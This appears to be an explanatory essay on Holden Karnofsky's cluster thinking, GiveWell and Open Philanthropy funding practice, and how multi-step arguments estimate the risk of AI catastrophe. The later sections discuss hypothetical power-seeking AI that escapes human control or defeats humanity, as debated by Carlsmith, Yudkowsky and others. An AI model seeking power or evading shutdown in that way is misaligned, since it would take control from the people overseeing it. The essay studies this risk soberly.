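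Bates also estimated how much it would be worth paying to resolve particular questions, including about $500,000 to repeat an important deworming study. These figures were only illustrative, since Bates had guessed many of the ranges behind them. Bates thought GiveWell might trust its model more if it could express how much less certain it was about deworming than about malaria nets. One weakness of cluster thinking is that people usually judge robustness by feel. Simulation is a good remedy because it can at least show how easily a conclusion changes when its known inputs change.

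A former GiveWell analyst had drawn nearly the opposite lesson in Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019). The analyst, who had been in charge of GiveWell's main cost-effectiveness models, thought many uncertainties don't correspond to any definite probability. For example, someone estimating the chance that scientists will learn to emulate a whole human brain within a lifetime might say one in 10,000, then one in 100, and then settle on one in 1,000. The analyst also objected to Karnofsky calling his 2011 adjustments Bayesian, because Karnofsky relied on intuition and said he couldn't usefully state his prior. The analyst proposed consulting several models and trusting opportunities that look good under many of them. This closely resembles cluster thinking, although the analyst didn't cite the 2014 essay.

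GiveWell now seems to give its cost-effectiveness estimates more weight than it did in 2013. In 2025 it generally considered only opportunities that it estimated to be at least 8 times as cost-effective as its benchmark, and its grants averaged about 16 times the benchmark. GiveWell (2026) calls its cost-effectiveness analyses the most important input into its recommendations, but still describes the numbers as extremely rough and doesn't base decisions on them alone.

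### Dividing money between worldviews

GiveWell Labs had a harder problem, because it was comparing causes as different as animal welfare, global catastrophes and intellectual property law. In the 2014 essay, Karnofsky expected to recommend giving to several such causes without ever settling the moral questions that could make one of them clearly best. He thought a small donor might pick just a few promising ideas, but a large funder should support several causes, even if the arguments for them rest on contradictory assumptions.

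Karnofsky's team took a similar view of the far future that year. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that a future civilization could be so large that even a tiny reduction in the risk of losing it would outweigh almost any other benefit. The team gave this argument limited weight but still made global catastrophic risks a priority.

Open Philanthropy later turned the practice into a policy it called worldview diversification, which Karnofsky explained in 2016. A worldview here is a set of debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving, such as the belief that animals' suffering matters nearly as much as people's. Open Philanthropy would put substantial money behind each worldview it found highly plausible. This resembles sandboxing, because a worldview doesn't get the whole budget just because it implies enormous stakes. But a cluster thinker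 weighs the perspectives to reach one decision, while worldview diversification divides the money among them. Karnofsky also had reasons for the policy that don't depend on cluster thinking, such as the diminishing returns from spending everything on one cause.

Hits-based giving, which Karnofsky also described in 2016, is harder to reconcile with the essay. It means funding projects that will probably fail, in the hope that a few huge successes will make up for the rest, much as venture capitalists do. Karnofsky was willing to support projects that lacked strong evidence or went against expert opinion, both of which a cluster thinker would normally count against a project. However, hits-based giving resembles the essay's exception for promising new ideas, applied on a much larger scale.

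Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It says it divides its funding among causes by potential impact, then looks for the grants with the highest expected impact per dollar within each cause. It uses different methods for different kinds of work and accepts that its estimates are never exact.

### Karnofsky's change of mind about AI

Karnofsky was sceptical of AI risk when he wrote the 2011 posts, and others quickly saw how his argument might apply to it. The blog post *Error adjusted expected value* (2011) welcomed the argument as a reason to treat a well-established estimate of asteroid risk differently from a rough guess that some futuristic technology will destroy the world. Amodei wrote in the comments on the August post that most of the extreme technologies people worried about were poorly understood and relatively far off, and that it was unclear whether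 some of them posed a real threat.

In 2012 Karnofsky explained why he would not recommend donating to the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a research group focused on the dangers of advanced AI. He thought its plan for a safe AI could itself be dangerous, and that it had neglected the possibility of building AI as a tool that gives people information instead of acting on its own. He also objected that the institute's scenario depended on many more claims all being true than it seemed to, which made it unlikely.

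Two years later, he admitted that he had underrated some arguments about global catastrophic risks. In the GiveWell essay, he also explained how to persuade him of an argument that he gave little weight even though he could find no flaw in it. He said its supporters should make it less uncertain, for instance by finding different kinds of evidence for the same conclusion. For example, he had become more confident that donations do more good in poor countries after learning that people he respected agreed, that sceptical estimates of the cost of saving a life were still impressive, and that aid agencies had helped to eradicate smallpox.

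His views on AI seem to have changed in much the same way. In 2016 he described three issues on which he had changed his mind, and wrote that he now saw AI risk as far more important. The field had progressed quickly, and conversations with AI researchers had not produced the strong rebuttals he had once expected. For a cluster thinker, the lack of rebuttals weakens one of the main outside views against worrying, the assumption that experts know why the argument is wrong.

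In 2021 Karnofsky asked how strong the evidence should be before people accept that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, may arrive this century. He argued that the claim needs less evidence than its strangeness suggests, because several ways of looking at history and economic growth already make this century seem unusual. That year he estimated the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100. He joined Anthropic in January 2025.

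Karnofsky therefore doesn't seem to have abandoned cluster thinking. He relaxed his demand for normality as he became convinced that the case was more robust than it had looked. He reported a change in his beliefs as well as his grants. The grants alone wouldn't prove that he had changed his mind, because under hits-based giving he could have funded work on AI risk while still thinking the danger unlikely. His 2021 estimates cover only when transformative AI might arrive, and the argument that it would lead to a catastrophe requires further steps.

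## Do the essay's arguments count against multi-step AI catastrophe stories?

Arguments that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe usually have several steps, so they look like the long chains of reasoning Karnofsky warned about. His essay gives a reason to limit how much such an argument influences a decision, but it isn't evidence that a catastrophe is less likely. Many people who doubt these arguments multiply the probabilities of several steps to get a low probability of catastrophe, which is sequence thinking too.

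### How people use the essay in debates about AI

Few people seem to have cited the essay as a reason to doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe. It comes up in online discussions of AI safety mainly when people are deciding what to do. Some cite it as a reason to distrust calculations in which AI safety groups do vastly more good per dollar than health charities. Karnofsky used it similarly, since these calculations multiply several guesses by enormous stakes, and nobody can check the result the way researchers can check whether bednets reduce malaria.

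Others cite the essay in defence of AI safety work. Suppose a new law would make AI companies report dangerous incidents, and a critic calls it pointless unless researchers also learn to control very capable AI. The critic is relying on a single model in which both the law and that ability are necessary. A cluster thinker might support the law anyway, because it looks useful from several angles and the critic's model may leave out ways it could help. But a sequence thinker could add those ways to the model, so the example shows a problem with oversimplified models more than with sequence thinking.

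The forecaster Nuño Sempere argues more directly against confident predictions of catastrophe, without relying on the essay. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023), he distrusts chains of reasoning that use imperfect concepts. Many of the arguments he had absorbed came from people imagining AI designs quite unlike today's, so he isn't sure which of their worries still apply. He compares these arguments to the plausible claim that a tax on land value causes no inefficiency because the supply of land is fixed. But someone has to measure what the land is worth, and that may cause inefficiency.

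Sempere also suspects that the arguments people hear are a biased sample. Someone who finds AI risk plausible may spend years developing the case for it, while someone who finds it absurd usually works on something else. He put the chance of doom at around 10% and thought estimates of 70% or 80% within our lifetimes were probably wrong.

Sempere's worry about imperfect concepts is much like Karnofsky's worry about robustness, but Sempere uses it to lower his probability of catastrophe, whereas a cluster thinker could leave the probability alone and give it less weight. Sempere's practical conclusions are closer to cluster thinking. He looks more favourably on measures such as bunkers because they could protect against many dangers.

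### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, who worked at Open Philanthropy, set out one version of the catastrophe argument in enough detail to test. He considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could gain from having power over people.

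Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. His premises cover the years up to 2070, and he gives each one a probability on the assumption that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
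| Safe systems are much harder to build than ones that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%, and in May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. He called his numbers unstable. When he tried low and high probabilities for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%. The estimate isn't robust by Karnofsky's standard, but that doesn't justify lowering it, since most of the range lies above 5%.

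Carlsmith points out that the product is also a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if some of the premises are false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He thought such cases might add a percentage point or two. He left out catastrophes that don't involve AI seeking power, such as people using AI to do terrible things.

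*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same point in general terms. Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid even when the steps depend on one another, but the product covers only one chain of steps, and the total risk includes every other route as well. For instance, a calculation that starts with a sudden catastrophe leaves out the possibility that people lose control gradually and permanently.

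Carlsmith worried that the number of premises might affect the answer, so he tried again with only three. He gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. This is a weak check, since he was trying to keep his numbers consistent. He also warned that with fewer premises, a single broad one can hide several things that all need to happen.

AI progress has made the first two premises more likely. By 2026, companies were selling AI agents that could plan and finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. These agents fall short of the systems Carlsmith described, but they show that AI can plan over longer periods and that companies are eager to build AI that does. If both premises were certain and his other numbers stayed the same, the product would rise to about 10%. Most of the remaining doubt is about whether people can make such systems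 safe and whether they could stop one that went wrong, and better agents alone don't resolve it.

### A five-stage argument for a low risk

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. A philosophy blogger called Bentham's Bulldog reviewed the book and estimated the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment from misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with people's, at 2.6%. Max Harms, in *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, lists the blogger's five ways for humanity to escape:

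- People never build superintelligent agents (10%).
- Ordinary training gives the AI acceptable goals (70%).
- Ordinary training fails, but better methods work (70%).
- The AI does something alarming before it is powerful enough to win, and people shut it down (60%).
- The AI can't defeat humanity even if it tries (20%).

Each figure is conditional on the earlier escapes having failed, so the chance that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%.

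The blogger also used the five stages to challenge people who are nearly certain of doom. Even if each stage has a 90% chance of going wrong, the chance that they all do is only 59%. At 80% each, it is 33%. Someone who thinks these are the right stages and is 90% sure of catastrophe must believe that each one has about a 98% chance of going wrong, on average. The challenge is fair, and anyone that confident should be able to explain why each stage is almost sure to go wrong.

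The 2.6% figure is much harder to defend than the challenge, because it depends on the blogger's own guesses. If ordinary training and better methods each had a 50% chance of working, the figure would be 7.2%. The blogger called even a 2.6% risk insane and wanted the world to do far more to reduce it. He gave a separate 8% chance to catastrophes in which people misuse AI.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

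Harms objects that the blogger's method tends to produce low numbers whatever the subject, a problem Yudkowsky had named the multiple-stage fallacy years earlier. *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* uses the example of Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six things Trump had to do and gave each a 50% chance, which multiplies to 1.6%. When Yudkowsky wrote his post, Trump had already done four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would do the other two, while prediction markets put it at 74%, and Trump went on to win the nomination.

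Yudkowsky sees three problems with this kind of estimate. When people imagine the earlier stages coming true, they don't revise their probabilities for the later stages enough. They forget there may be other routes to the same outcome. They also tend to choose middling probabilities, so they can make almost anything look unlikely by adding stages.

Failing to update on earlier steps can make the final estimate much too low. Suppose you think advanced AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it is hard, each of five safeguards has a 90% chance of failing, and if it is easy, each has a 30% chance. Any one safeguard then has a 60% chance of failing, and multiplying five of these 60% chances together gives about an 8% chance that all five fail. But each failure is evidence that AI is hard to control, so the chance that the next safeguard fails rises from 60% to 75%, 84%, 88% and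 89%. Multiplying these five probabilities gives the correct answer, about 30%.

The blogger knew about the fallacy and said he had taken the earlier failures into account. But he gave better methods a 70% chance of working after ordinary training had failed, the same chance he gave ordinary training. If ordinary training fails, the problem is probably harder than he expected, which should make him less hopeful about the alternatives. He could reply that researchers would try much harder by then. We can't tell from the numbers alone whether he balanced these considerations correctly.

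Yudkowsky also called Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics will work an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. Kaufman disagreed in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), noting that all his probabilities were conditional, as a footnote had explained. He saw only one realistic route to revival, since he gave the main alternative less than a 0.1% chance. He admitted that his first version gave too high a chance, 75%, to failure for unspecified "other reasons", but said he had since fixed this. He also accepted that it is really hard to imagine being surprised several times in a row and to update accordingly.

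Kaufman still thought that breaking a problem into stages usually helps. Businesses do it to predict how many people who see an offer will buy something, and he says this works much better than guessing the total. In a discussion of Yudkowsky's post, a former Good Judgment Project forecaster recalled that the project's top forecasters used the method all the time.

That is good evidence that the method isn't a fallacy in itself. It is weaker evidence that the method works for AI catastrophe, because a business can measure how many customers get through each stage and correct its estimates, while nobody has a record of how often superintelligent AI escapes human control.

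### The same mistake in reverse

People can also make a catastrophe look too likely by splitting survival into many steps. Harms imagines someone who gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligent AI in each of the next hundred years, because 99% feels like a reasonable guess for a year they know little about. Multiplying those chances gives a 37% chance of surviving the century and a 63% chance that AI kills everyone. He uses the example to warn against filling in each step of a detailed story with a vague outside view.

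Soares has argued that AI catastrophe is disjunctive, because many things must go right for humanity to survive and a failure in any one could cause catastrophe. Sempere felt social pressure to accept Soares's view that Carlsmith's method is biased toward low numbers. He preferred to divide his probability between that explanation and the possibility that the estimates are low because a catastrophe really does require several things to happen. For instance, AI could cause a great disaster without causing extinction.

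Disjunctive arguments are just as sensitive to small errors. If someone lists ten independent routes to catastrophe and gives each a 10% chance, the chance that at least one happens is 65%. If each route's true chance is 2%, the total is only 18%. The risk of error is greater when people give no numbers and say only that there are many ways for things to go wrong.

The five-stage argument is conjunctive about catastrophe and disjunctive about survival, since people survive if any one escape works. Calling an argument conjunctive or disjunctive therefore doesn't show which side has the better case. Both sides still have to discuss whether each escape would work and whether the same underlying problem could defeat several at once.

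### When the whole calculation may be wrong

Sempere distinguishes between the probability a model gives and the probability someone should believe after considering that the model may be wrong. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) expresses a similar idea with a formula. If X is a disaster and A means that the argument about its probability is sound, then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

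The paper applies the formula to the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared could destroy the Earth. Even if the argument for its safety had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15% for the risk to be worth taking. The paper concludes that it would be too bold to assume such a low figure without a substantive argument for it.

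The same reasoning limits confidence in either direction about AI. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance that the five-stage calculation is badly wrong, and that the risk of catastrophe would be 15% in that case. The overall risk is then 0.8 × 2.6% + 0.2 × 15%, or about 5%, roughly twice the blogger's figure. Applying the same doubts to an argument that puts the risk at 95% lowers the estimate to 79%. Someone who thinks the risk would be much lower than 15% if the argument failed would get a lower total, so this adjustment needs judgment too.

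Cluster thinking limits how much an uncertain calculation can influence a decision. A cluster thinker deciding whether to fund AI safety research could treat Carlsmith's estimate as one perspective among several. Another might be his own sense that specific visions of the future usually turn out wrong. The same limit applies to the blogger's 2.6% estimate, which is no more robust than Carlsmith's and so can't justify ignoring the problem.

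The case for doubting an unusual argument is also weaker when the situation is unusual. In the GiveWell essay, Karnofsky writes that people often need sequence thinking to predict well in radically unfamiliar contexts, where patterns from familiar ones may not hold. A world with an AI more capable than any human would be such a context. Cotton-Barratt suggested in the comments that people should re-examine their assumptions when several models give very different answers. That seems more useful here than immediately choosing a weight for each model.

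The argument also needs to be more robust to justify some actions than others. Funding research costs little and would be useful under many assumptions, so even a moderately robust case can support it. Yudkowsky and Soares want the world to stop developing superintelligence until people have better methods, which would require much larger sacrifices. A cluster thinker would want a more robust case for that, but that case wouldn't have to show that doom is nearly certain. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer* (2025), Karnofsky gives roughly even odds that things go well if people remain reckless.

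### What forecasters say

Asking good forecasters hasn't settled the matter. The Forecasting Research Institute had 22 people who disagreed about AI risk discuss it at length, but neither side moved much toward the other. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments), gave 0.12%.

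Combining their answers doesn't help much. The ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, while the geometric mean (the square root of their product) is about 1.5%. Someone who wants to follow the forecasters must still decide which average to use or which group to trust.

The institute has also checked some older predictions about AI progress. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI systems did so in July 2025. Both groups underestimated progress, but the superforecasters were further off. That is a reason to trust superforecasters less on how soon people will build very capable AI. It is a much weaker reason to doubt them on whether such an AI would seek power or whether people could stop it, because nobody has yet been able to score forecasts on those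 questions.
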